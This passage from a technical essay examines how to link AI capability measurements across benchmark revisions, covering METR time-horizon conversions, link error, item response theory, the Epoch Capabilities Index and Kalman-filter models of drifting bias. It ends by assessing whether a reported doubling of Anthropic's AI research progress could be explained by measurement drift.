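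The choice of conversion matters for models that METR measured only on the first suite. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes there, ahead of GPT-5's 138. Comparing its old figure with GPT-5's new one of 214 would reverse the order. The line converts Codex-Max's horizon to 230 minutes and the two-step conversion converts it to 212, so the two models look about equally good. The constant shift gives 166, which puts Codex-Max well behind GPT-5 and is probably wrong.

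### What the slope does to a trend

A slope of 1.26 multiplies every difference in log horizon by 1.26 but leaves the models' release dates unchanged. Log horizon therefore grows 26% faster, and a doubling time of 165 days becomes 165/1.26, or 131 days. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 also fell from 165 to 131 days between the two suites.

The change of suite can therefore account for the whole difference, so the difference isn't evidence that progress sped up. The match between the two ratios doesn't independently confirm the slope, though, because METR fitted both trends to largely the same horizons. METR describes progress as 20% more rapid on version 1.1. More exactly, the doubling time is 21% shorter and the growth rate is 26% higher.

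Evaluators can use anchors to convert one doubling time into the other, but not to determine which is right, because that depends on which suite better represents the target population. Until evaluators settle this, any claim about the speed of progress needs to include the suite's name and an uncertainty of roughly a quarter from the choice of suite alone.

Claims of acceleration are more reliable when both periods are measured on the same suite. On the first suite, the doubling time was 165 days for models released since 2023 and 109 days for those released since 2024, a ratio of 1.52. On version 1.1, the figures are 131 and 89 days, a ratio of 1.48. A straight-line conversion changes both doubling times by the same factor, so it didn't create this apparent acceleration, although a curved conversion could have.

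Joining two suites without conversion is riskier. For its trend since 2019, METR keeps the first-suite values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and uses version 1.1 for the later models it re-estimated. The doubling time is 196 days, the same as before. But METR lowered its estimate for GPT-4 and did not re-estimate GPT-3.5, so the joined series probably shows too little progress between those two models, followed by growth on the steeper new scale. A reader could easily mistake this pattern for acceleration. METR notes that the joined trend looks slightly less linear.

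If the straight line also held for models weaker than GPT-4, converting the three early values would shorten the doubling time of the whole series to about 155 days. Checking whether it holds there would require testing a model that weak again.

### Beyond the strongest anchor

A conversion has the least support for the newest models, which are usually the ones of most interest. The strongest of the seven anchors, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the first suite. A line fitted to the other six anchors has a slope of 1.33 and predicts a horizon of about 530 minutes for it on the new suite. METR measured 320 minutes, so the prediction is 0.73 doublings too high. The unconverted value is only 0.15 doublings too low.

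Opus 4.5 lies 0.45 doublings below the line even when the fit includes it. The true conversion may flatten for strong models. This is plausible because the first suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so the longest old horizons depended on very few tasks, and the new suite added others.

Extending the line to a model with a 12-hour horizon on the first suite would give 23 hours on version 1.1, but an evaluator has no good reason to believe that figure. It is safer to run the newest model on both suites, or to report its horizon only on the new scale and say that no conversion exists.

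### Link error

The conversion would have come out differently with other anchors. The uncertainty that this adds to any comparison across runs is called link error. For two independent results, the standard error of the difference becomes:

√(s₁² + s₂² + L²)

where L is the link error. If the conversion has a slope, it also stretches the old result's sampling error, so s₁ has to be on the new scale.

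The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, has long dealt with this problem. Each round keeps some questions from earlier rounds and replaces others. PISA's analysts publish link errors and add them to the standard error when they compare a country's scores across years, but not when they compare two countries in the same round.

In an invented example, a country's score has a sampling error of 2 points in each of two rounds, and the link error is 3 points. Including the link error raises the standard error of the change from 2.8 to 4.1 points, and the smallest significant change from 5.5 to 8.1. Averaging over 30 countries would reduce the sampling error of the average change to about half a point, but the link error would still be 3, because a mistake in the conversion shifts every country's score by the same amount. Likewise, fitting a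 trend through many AI models does not reduce the link error.

For METR's constant shift, the seven individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.65 doublings. Dividing by √7 gives a link error of 0.25. For the straight line, the link error is smallest near the middle of the anchors and grows towards the ends:

| Horizon on the first suite | Converted to version 1.1 | Shift in doublings | Link error in doublings |
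|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 3.3 minutes | −0.86 | 0.26 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | +0.01 | 0.14 |
| 4 hours | 5.8 hours | +0.53 | 0.21 |
| 12 hours | 23 hours | +0.95 | 0.31 |
| 48 hours | 133 hours | +1.47 | 0.44 |

The last two rows lie beyond the anchors and are far too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the line continues.

Link error is the uncertainty in the line itself. Individual models also scatter around the line, with a standard deviation of 0.37 doublings. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the link error is 0.19 doublings, and combining it with the scatter gives 0.42, a little less than the sampling error of a typical horizon. Part of the scatter around the line comes from sampling error in the anchors, so adding a model's own sampling error counts some of that error twice. Resampling the tasks for all models together and repeating the whole conversion each time avoids this.

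Link errors accumulate when an evaluator converts through several updates. If each conversion has an independent link error of 0.25 doublings, the total error is 0.35 doublings after two conversions and 0.50 after four. Slopes multiply, so two updates with a slope of 1.26 each would stretch the original scale by a factor of 1.59. An evaluator can avoid much of this by keeping a few old models running and linking the latest run directly to the first.

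### Item response theory

With many runs, converting one pair at a time wastes information. Item response theory allows an evaluator to fit all the results together. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as a family of mathematical models that relate an unobservable trait to observed responses. Its original use was in education, to compare students who had taken different exams. In doublings, a common form is:

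P(success) = 1 / (1 + 2^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. If a is 1, each doubling of ability doubles the odds of success.

METR's success curve is the special case in which a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time people take to complete it. Item response theory instead estimates difficulty based on which models succeed at the task.

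Suppose model A was tested only in the old run and solved a task in half its attempts, so its ability equals the task's difficulty. Model B was tested only in the new run and solved the same task in 80% of its attempts, which is odds of 4 to 1. If a is 1, B is two doublings above the task and therefore two doublings above A, although the two models never shared a run. A joint fit combines many such comparisons and gives more weight to the informative ones.

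To fit several runs jointly, the evaluator gives each model one ability and each unchanged task one difficulty, however many runs they appear in. Drift enters as an extra term for each run:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + 2^(−a(θ + b − d)))

The evaluator sets b to zero for one run and estimates it for the others. Repeated models make this possible because their θ can't change between runs. If the new scaffold helps some models more than others, b has to differ by model, and the evaluator needs several repeated models of each kind to estimate it.

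*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which different values fit the data equally well. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does dividing them all by a constant and multiplying *a* by that constant. The analyst therefore has to fix a zero point and a unit. If the data split into two groups with no model or task in common, each group has its own zero and unit, and fixing them for one group doesn't fix them for the other. This is the same identification problem as before, and a more sophisticated fit doesn't remove it.

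When the purpose is to measure a trend, the linking model should not include release dates, because the trend it assumes would then affect how runs are placed on the common scale. Even a good joint fit does not establish how the trend will continue. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted a joint item response model to METR's data with several trend curves. The curves fitted past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

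### Finding anchor tasks that have changed

A task only works as an anchor if it is as hard in the new run as in the old one. Its answer may have leaked, or an update to a software library may have broken it. The evaluator can look for such tasks as follows:

1. Fit the old and new runs separately, which gives two difficulties for each shared task.
2. Calculate each task's change in difficulty and subtract the median change, so that both runs have the same zero point.
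3. Divide what remains by its standard error, and examine tasks that moved by more than about three standard errors.
4. If a task has really changed, give it a separate difficulty in each run so that it no longer acts as an anchor. Then fit again, because the median may have moved.

The median matters here because one leaked task can shift the average. If one of ten anchor tasks becomes three doublings easier for new models because its solution is online, and the other nine don't change, the average difficulty falls by 0.3 doublings. An evaluator who keeps all ten as anchors and weights them equally would credit every new model with 0.3 doublings of progress that didn't happen. The median change stays at zero, and the leaked task stands out.

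METR's update would provide 115 anchor tasks for this method: the 102 unchanged tasks and 13 for which METR revised only the human completion time, which the fit doesn't use. The other 40 revised tasks had new definitions and should get new difficulties. With 115 tests, about six tasks would cross the usual 5% threshold by chance, so a stricter threshold makes sense.

The check fails if most of the anchors have leaked, because the median then moves with them and the result looks exactly like a general improvement in capability. Distinguishing leakage from improvement requires tasks that developers have never seen.

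A change in a task's relative difficulty can also reflect real progress. Claude Opus 4.6 became much better at METR's public machine-learning research tasks, which made them easier relative to the rest, probably because the model had improved at repeated optimisation. Automatically dropping every task whose relative difficulty changed would remove some of this progress along with the faults. It is better to drop a task only after reading the attempts and finding a fault that explains the change.

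### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies item response theory to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. The index connects benchmarks through models that developers or evaluators have tested on several of them.

The formula has the same shape as the one for tasks:

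expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Ho and colleagues fitted the original version to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with three or fewer benchmark results. The scores cover less than a fifth of the possible combinations, and the fit depends on different models having taken some of the same benchmarks. They chose the values that minimised the squared errors plus a penalty on extreme values. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, to zero and its slope to one.

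Epoch now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Each benchmark has its own level of noise. The published score is the average of the plausible values, with a 90% interval. A model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to qualify.

Two models fix the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always 130 and GPT-5 is always 150, so the conversion from the raw capability C is:

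ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The scores of the two anchor models are fixed, so they have no uncertainty on this scale, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The intervals for two newer models therefore both include any uncertainty about the anchors. To compare the newer models, an analyst should calculate the difference between their scores within each set of plausible values.

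This formula also helps explain why old scores move. Epoch AI refits everything when new results arrive, and warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose data haven't changed. Suppose new results raise GPT-5's raw capability by a tenth of the gap between the two anchors. GPT-5 stays at 150, but a model that previously scored 166 falls to 162.7 with no new results of its own. The further a model is above GPT-5, the more a change in the gap affects it. Jaeho Lee, in Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166, while another Epoch page from September 2026 gives it 167. A refit could easily produce a difference of that size.

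New benchmarks also cause the estimates to change. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve near zero. When stronger models arrive, the estimated difficulty should fall, and the capability estimates that depend on it will change too. Anyone citing an ECI score therefore needs to give the date of the fit, and anyone studying a trend should take all the scores from one fit.

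The index has no term for drift in the scaffold. Ho and colleagues took many scores from external sources, which generally used different scaffolds for different models. If those differences are random, they only add noise, but if one developer always reports results with a better scaffold, the index will overestimate the capability of that developer's models. Epoch's own evaluations and independent leaderboards reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

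A single capability score also hides real differences between models. Lee reports that Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trails it 164 to 167 in software engineering. A link between two runs of software tasks should therefore use software engineering anchors, even if a general index has many more anchors.

### Human time as a common scale

Human task times might seem to make anchors unnecessary. If a one-hour task were equally hard for AI models in every suite, an evaluator could compare horizons from runs that share nothing. Nguyen and Fithian tested how closely human time tracks difficulty when they refitted METR's results. Their main model is a version of item response theory with:

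difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + effect of the task family + effect of the task

All 26 models share the function f, a spline (a smooth curve made of several joined pieces) that never decreases. METR had tried giving each model its own spline, but those splines predicted left-out tasks less well than a simple logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian also allow for the correlation between repeated attempts at a task.

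The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat and human time predicts difficulty poorly. To check the fit, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their model was more accurate than METR's common-slope curve on all 12 measures. The improvement was mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to distinguish from chance. The two curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the flat stretch matters much more for the early part of METR's trend than for current models.

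Where the curve is flat, a small change in ability produces a large change in the horizon. Evaluators should therefore link runs on the ability scale and convert abilities into horizons only at the end. METR's published horizons already behave much like abilities. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to match METR's horizons, the two agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than METR's horizons agree with the horizons Nguyen and Fithian estimated. So METR's horizon for GPT-4 is a good measure of where the model ranks, even if it is a doubtful measure of which tasks the model can do.

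The flat stretch may also explain some of GPT-4's fall between METR's suites. The slope and position of a straight line fitted to a curved relationship depend on which task lengths are common in the data. Adding 73 tasks could then move a weak model's horizon even though neither the model nor the old tasks changed. Fitting the spline model to each suite separately would help test this.

Other studies disagree about how well human time predicts difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted an item response model across several benchmarks and found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It then used this relationship to estimate human times for new benchmarks from AI results alone. But *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.42 between human time and difficulty on 1,676 tasks. Both findings can be true if average difficulty rises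 steadily with human time while individual tasks vary widely around that average.

Random variation of that kind largely averages out over many tasks, but a systematic difference between suites doesn't. If the one-hour tasks in a new suite are of a type that AI models do poorly on, the whole difference will appear as drift in a comparison based on human time. Using human time is also riskier for longer tasks, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship should continue beyond the current limit of about 30 hours. Human time therefore can't replace repeated models and tasks, although it makes a linked scale easier to interpret.

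Future linking would be easier if evaluators published ability and time horizon as separate results. METR may be moving in this direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has separate appendices on estimating task difficulty, time-horizon diagnostics, and the modelling method for a measure called MCI. Whatever the model, an outsider can link it to later runs only if the evaluator also publishes the individual attempts, the version of every task and the list of anchors.

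## Modelling bias that drifts from run to run

Anchors show how much the bias changed between two runs, but not how large it was in the first run. If the human task times are too long in both runs, every linked result is too high, and the anchors don't reveal the error. An evaluator who wants an interval for true capability therefore needs to model how large the bias might be and how much of it persists from one run to the next.

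### From a fixed bias to a drifting one

For one AI model measured in several runs, the measurement equation becomes:

yₖ = θ + bₖ + eₖ

where k is the number of the run. The simplest assumption is that the bias is the same in every run. The evaluator doesn't know its size, and describes it by a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of, say, half a doubling. This suits an error that every run inherits, such as human task times that the evaluator measured once and keeps using.

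At the other extreme, each run has its own bias, unrelated to the previous run's, as when a scoring bug appears in one version and disappears in the next. Such biases average out over many runs, as sampling errors do. Most series probably contain both kinds of bias, so a run's bias is a part shared across runs plus a part specific to that run.

Changes can also accumulate. In a random walk, each run keeps all of the previous bias and adds a new random step:

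bₖ = bₖ₋₁ + wₖ

If the steps have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the bias typically moves by 0.5 after one update, 1 after four and 2 after sixteen. The random walk suits an evaluator who keeps adding tasks and changing scaffolds without going back to check the old results. It has no upper limit, though, which is implausible if the evaluator also looks for faults and repairs them. Then a better assumption is that part of the old bias disappears at each update:

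bₖ = φ·bₖ₋₁ + wₖ

where φ lies between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, half of the old bias remains after one update and a quarter after two. This last equation includes the others as special cases. Setting φ to 1 gives the random walk, setting it to 0 gives an independent bias for each run, and setting it to 1 with no new steps gives the fixed bias.

The table gives the typical difference in bias between an old run and the current one. The standard deviation is 0.5 doublings for each independent bias and for each new step.

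| Assumption | 1 update apart | 4 updates apart | 16 updates apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Random walk | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Decay with φ = 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For neighbouring runs, the last three assumptions give similar answers. They differ a great deal for results that are many updates old.

### GPT-5 measured twice

METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 138 minutes with its first suite and 214 minutes with version 1.1. Each result has a standard error of about 0.52 doublings. The calculations here treat the two sampling errors as independent, although they are correlated because the suites share tasks.

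The simplest way to combine the results is to average their logarithms, giving slightly more weight to the more precise one. This gives 172 minutes. How wide the interval should be depends on the bias:

| Assumption about the bias | Standard error in doublings | 95% interval in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.37 | 104 to 284 |
| Independent bias in each run, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.51 | 86 to 344 |
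| The same, plus a shared bias with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.71 | 65 to 454 |

The first row gives the interval most people would calculate, which is too narrow even if there is no bias. If the correlation between the sampling errors is 0.7, the interval runs from 90 to 330 minutes.

For n equally precise runs, the standard error is:

√(τ² + (σ² + s²)/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the shared bias, σ that of each run's own bias, and s that of the sampling error. Only the second term shrinks as the evaluator adds runs. The next table gives the half-width of the 95% interval, in doublings, for the same three assumptions:

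| Number of runs | No bias | Independent bias | Independent and shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

The shared bias keeps the half-width above 0.98 doublings however many runs there are, and two runs without a shared bias would do almost as well. An evaluator who has two runs and some money left should usually spend it on reducing the shared bias, for example by paying experienced specialists to repeat the human timings. If that cut τ from 0.5 to 0.25, the half-width for two runs would fall from 1.40 to 1.11, about the same reduction as five more runs would give.

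### A filter for capability and bias

When there are more than a few runs, and most include new models, the evaluator needs a systematic way to update the estimates. The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, does this for quantities that change over time and are measured with error. At each point, it keeps a best estimate of every unknown (together called the state) and the uncertainty of those estimates. Here the state is θ and b. The errors in their estimates have variances Vθ and Vb and covariance C.

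Each cycle has two halves. The first predicts the state at the next run. A prime marks a predicted value:

- θ′ = θ + g
- b′ = φb
- Vθ′ = Vθ + qθ
- Vb′ = φ²Vb + qb
- C′ = φC

g is the gain in capability that the evaluator expects between the models in the two runs, and qθ is the variance of that gain. Both are zero if the second run tests the same model again. qb is the variance of the new step in the bias.

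The second half compares the prediction with the new result y:

- v = y − θ′ − b′ (the surprise)
- S = Vθ′ + Vb′ + 2C′ + s² (the variance of the surprise)
- Kθ = (Vθ′ + C′)/S and Kb = (Vb′ + C′)/S (the shares of the surprise assigned to capability and bias)
- θ = θ′ + Kθ·v and b = b′ + Kb·v
- Vθ = Vθ′ − Kθ²S, Vb = Vb′ − Kb²S and C = C′ − KθKbS

GPT-5's two results make a complete cycle. The example assumes that the evaluator knew nothing about the model's capability beforehand, the first run's bias has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the bias then follows a random walk whose steps also have a standard deviation of 0.5.

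1. Start from the first run. The estimate of θ is log₂ 138, or 7.11, and the estimate of b is 0. Vθ is 0.27 for sampling error plus 0.25 for bias, or 0.52. Vb is 0.25 and C is −0.25. The covariance is negative because, if the bias is higher than the evaluator thinks, the capability is lower by the same amount.
2. Predict the second run. The model is the same, so θ′ stays at 7.11 and Vθ′ at 0.52. The new step raises Vb′ to 0.50. C′ stays at −0.25.
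3. Compare the prediction with the result. The second result is log₂ 214, or 7.74, so the surprise is 0.63 doublings. S is 0.52 + 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.27, or 0.79.
4. Divide the surprise. Kθ is 0.27/0.79, or 0.34, and Kb is 0.25/0.79, or 0.32. Capability therefore rises by 0.22 and bias by 0.20. The filter treats the remaining 0.21 as a difference in sampling error.
5. Update the uncertainty. Vθ falls to 0.43 and Vb to 0.42, while C moves to −0.34.

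The new estimate is 160 minutes, with an interval from 66 to 390. It is closer to the first result because, in a random walk that starts near zero, the later run is likely to have the larger bias. If instead half of the first run's bias disappears with the update and the new step has a standard deviation of only 0.25, the estimate becomes 179 minutes, with an interval from 87 to 370, and is closer to the second result. METR's repairs to faulty tasks are a reason to prefer the second assumption, but the new tasks and the new platform could have introduced new bias.

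After the first version of this update, θ and b each have a standard error of 0.65, but the standard error of their sum is only 0.42. The two results therefore allow a fairly good estimate of what METR's current procedure would report for GPT-5, but a much less certain one of how that figure divides into capability and bias. The estimate of +0.20 for the bias comes mostly from the assumptions. With a fixed bias and no prior knowledge of capability, C equals −Vb, so Kb is zero and no number of runs changes the estimate of b.

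### Carrying the bias without estimating it

An estimate that comes mostly from assumptions can cause errors if it is used in later calculations as though it were a finding from the data. Stanley Schmidt, the NASA engineer who adapted Kalman's method for spacecraft navigation in the 1960s, developed a version that avoids this problem, now called the Schmidt-Kalman filter or "consider" filter. It includes the bias as a source of uncertainty but never corrects for it.

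The change to the equations is small. The evaluator sets Kb to zero, so that b keeps its prior value and Vb never shrinks in the update. Kθ has the same formula as before, and the covariance becomes:

C = C′ − Kθ(C′ + Vb′)

This filter differs from simply adding the bias variance to each run's sampling variance because it tracks C. The simpler method treats the bias as independent from run to run, so a shared bias would seem to average out.

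In the GPT-5 cycle, the consider filter gives exactly the same capability estimate and interval as the full filter. For the third run, however, the full filter predicts a result of about 184 minutes because it now estimates a bias of +0.20, whereas the consider filter predicts 160.

The choice of filter matters more when a new model does unexpectedly well. Suppose the trend suggests a horizon of 256 minutes, and the result is 512, one doubling higher. The forecast, the bias and the sampling error each have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. Both filters raise the capability estimate by a third of a doubling. The full filter also raises the bias estimate by a third of a doubling, and subtracts that amount from the next model's result. If the surprise was real progress, this correction makes the next model's estimate too low. The consider filter avoids this mistake, but it is less accurate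 if the bias was real and persists.

The consider filter is safer when the runs have few or no anchors, or when the drift variance is a guess. The full filter is better when each run includes enough repeated models to measure the drift directly. An evaluator can also combine the two by estimating the part of the bias that the anchors measure and carrying the rest as uncertainty. For METR's suites, the evaluator can estimate the change between versions from the seven repeated models, but should carry the error in the human times, which both versions share, as uncertainty. Neither filter helps if the evaluator's starting value for the bias variance is much too small.

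### Where the drift variance comes from

Repeated models are the best source. The shifts of METR's seven have a standard deviation of 0.65 doublings, or a variance of 0.42, but some of that scatter is sampling error, which the evaluator has to subtract:

drift variance ≈ variance of the shifts − average squared standard error of a shift

If the correlation r between the sampling errors of the two runs is 0.7, the average squared standard error is 0.18. This leaves a drift variance of 0.24, or a standard deviation of 0.49 doublings. If r is 0, the average squared standard error is 0.55, which is more than the total scatter, so the best estimate of the drift is zero. The drift estimate therefore depends heavily on r, as does the test for a conflict between runs. Each shift also contains the biases of two runs. If these are independent, each has half the drift variance. With r at 0.7, that gives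 a standard deviation of 0.35 doublings, so the 0.5 in the GPT-5 example is a little cautious.

This calculation covers only drift that differs between models. Drift that moves all models together appears in the average shift, and each update provides only one such average. Rerunning seventy models instead of seven would measure that shift more precisely but would help little in predicting the size of the next one.

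Crossed runs let the evaluator set a different variance for each kind of change. In METR's comparison of three models, the standard deviation across models was 0.45 doublings for the effect of the new suite and 0.25 for the effect of the new platform. If the two effects are independent, their combined standard deviation is 0.51. An evaluator changing only the platform could start from 0.25. Both figures include some sampling error, and three models is a very small sample.

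For changes that nobody has tested in this way, the record of past revisions is the next best guide. Suppose five revisions moved an evaluator's results by +0.1, −0.3, +0.2, 0 and −0.3 doublings. Their root mean square is 0.21 doublings. This measures the shifts from zero, which is better than measuring them from their own average because the next revision needn't go in the same direction. With only five shifts, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.13 to 0.52, even if the shifts are normally distributed. The record also omits any faults that nobody found.

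Expert judgement is often the only way to estimate the shared bias. METR, for example, guesses that noise in the human times calls for a correction of about −0.5 doublings for the strongest models, with a plausible range from −1.3 to 0. An evaluator who treats that as a 95% range gets a standard deviation of about 0.34. The uncorrected estimate is probably too high, so the evaluator should lower it by half a doubling as well as widen the interval.

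### What election polls can learn and benchmarks can't

Statisticians who combine election polls have a similar problem. Polling companies differ in how they reach people and weight the answers, so some consistently report higher support for a party than others do. The usual model, which the political scientist Simon Jackman applied to the 2004 Australian election campaign, has the same form as the measurement equation:

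poll result = true support on that day + pollster effect + sampling error

The model assumes that true support follows a random walk from day to day and that each polling company has a constant effect. Because several companies publish polls at about the same time, the model can separate a company's effect from a change in public opinion. If a company's polls are always two points above its competitors', its effect is two points higher than theirs, even if public opinion changes.

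As with linked benchmark runs, the polls alone show only how the companies' biases differ. Suppose three companies put a party at 48%, 50% and 52%, with negligible sampling error. An analyst who assumes that the biases average zero will estimate them at −2, 0 and +2 points. If the party then wins 47% of the vote and nobody changed their mind, the biases were actually +1, +3 and +5. The analyst estimated the differences correctly, but the polls alone couldn't show that they were three points too high on average.

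Past elections give analysts many observations of the polling industry's shared error. The average of these errors is a poor guide to the next election because their direction changes. American national polls understated support for the Democratic candidate in 2012 and for the Republican in 2016 and 2020. The variance of the errors is much more useful, because it indicates how much uncertainty to add to the next forecast. In the notation of the GPT-5 example, analysts can estimate τ from past elections.

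Unlike pollsters, who eventually see the election result, AI evaluators never learn a model's true time horizon. Better human timings or a more representative suite can reveal part of the shared bias. Records of how models perform in companies can reveal more, but those records are also biased and usually measure something other than the time horizon. Evaluators can therefore estimate something like a pollster effect for each suite, but they still have to choose τ largely by judgement.

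### Steady drift and faster progress

Random drift in the bias makes a trend uncertain. Suppose an evaluator runs a benchmark once a year, always on the newest model, and the bias follows a random walk with yearly steps of 0.5 doublings. After four years, the bias has typically moved one doubling from where it started, so a growth rate calculated from the first and last results is off by about 0.25 doublings a year, though this error shrinks with more years.

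Steady drift is worse. If capability grows by g doublings a year and the bias by d, the reported score grows by g + d, and the same results fit any pair of values with that sum. More runs make the sum more precise without revealing how it divides. A filter with separate terms for g and d still produces an answer, but the answer comes from the prior. If growth turns out faster than expected by some amount, the share that the filter assigns to drift is:

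variance of d / (variance of d + variance of g)

An evaluator whose prior standard deviations are 0.3 for drift and 0.5 for real growth would attribute 26% of any gap between expected and observed scores to drift, however many results they had.

METR's two suites give doubling times of 165 and 131 days, or about 2.2 and 2.8 doublings a year. Drift in the bias of just under 0.6 doublings a year would explain the whole difference. This drift can arise even if no time passes between runs, because the effect of the new suite rises with ability, and strong models are mostly recent.

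Better curve fitting can't distinguish accelerating capability from drift that bends the scores upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability, compared how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. This is a good test of whether the scores accelerated, but a curve with acceleration would also predict the later scores best if drift had bent them upwards. To separate drift from real acceleration, evaluators need models that are repeated across runs, or another measure whose bias has a different cause.

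### Anthropic's doubled rate of progress

The most important recent claim of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Their main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

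This ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, if automation of AI research plausibly explains that progress, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The interval for the ratio includes values on both sides of 2, so even a modest bias could change that conclusion.

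METR's judgement allows a wider range than its statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The newsletter thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. The range from 1.3 to 3 is about a third wider on a logarithmic scale. If METR meant 1.3 to 3 as a 95% range, it in effect added an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings of the ratio. If it meant something like an 80% range, the added error was about 0.4 doublings.

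Drift would have to be very large to produce the whole acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) refits METR's graph and puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. If real progress never sped up, the bias must have started to grow by 14 points a year at about that time. A true ratio of 1.3 would still require about nine. Drift at the same rate in both periods can't create an acceleration, because it adds equally to both slopes, so the drift itself would have to have changed in late 2025. Constant upward drift would instead pull the ratio of the slopes towards 1. With three points of it a year, the real rates would be about 26 and 12, and the true ratio 2.1.

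One possible source of drifting bias is a growing gap between performance on tasks that a program or a language model can grade and performance on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, explains that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. If Anthropic expanded this kind of training in 2025, its scores on checkable tasks could have accelerated without an equal acceleration elsewhere. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks. This wouldn't bias an estimate of ability on well-specified tasks, but it may be the largest bias in an estimate of ability in research as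 a whole.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concedes that he has little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His evidence of a growing gap between benchmarks and real work therefore doesn't test METR's estimate directly.

The choice of models could also affect the estimate. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model reported an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR attributes its higher figure, 1.9, to including new models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these include three that finished training between July and October 2026. Unreleased models are a better guide to what Anthropic can do today. But public models reach the graph only after a delay for testing and release, so adding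 unreleased ones mainly at the recent end could steepen the last part of the line. This can explain at most the increase from 1.7 to 1.9, about a fifth of the reported acceleration.

A single jump in scores can look like a steeper slope. Anthropic's Mythos models, first seen in 2026, are larger than its Opus models and scored well above the previous trend. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the slope changes ten weeks later. Allowing for the jump removes roughly a quarter to a third of the acceleration. A jump in bias, from a new scaffold or a changed set of benchmarks, would affect the fit in the same way. These refits are informal, and dprkay warns that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

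The index's own bias may change. Benchmark designers respond to what models can already do, and dprkay suggests that this could push the scores towards straight lines. If the AECI also overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues suspect of the original Epoch index, its scores for the latest models are too high. It would help if Anthropic published how the old scores change each time it refits the index.

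Some evidence counts against drift. In a comment posted after METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the late-2025 change of slope in Anthropic's index is also visible in the ordinary Epoch index, even without unreleased models. An error specific to Anthropic's version is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. But the two indices use similar methods, and a bias they share, such as the focus on checkable tasks, would affect both slopes.

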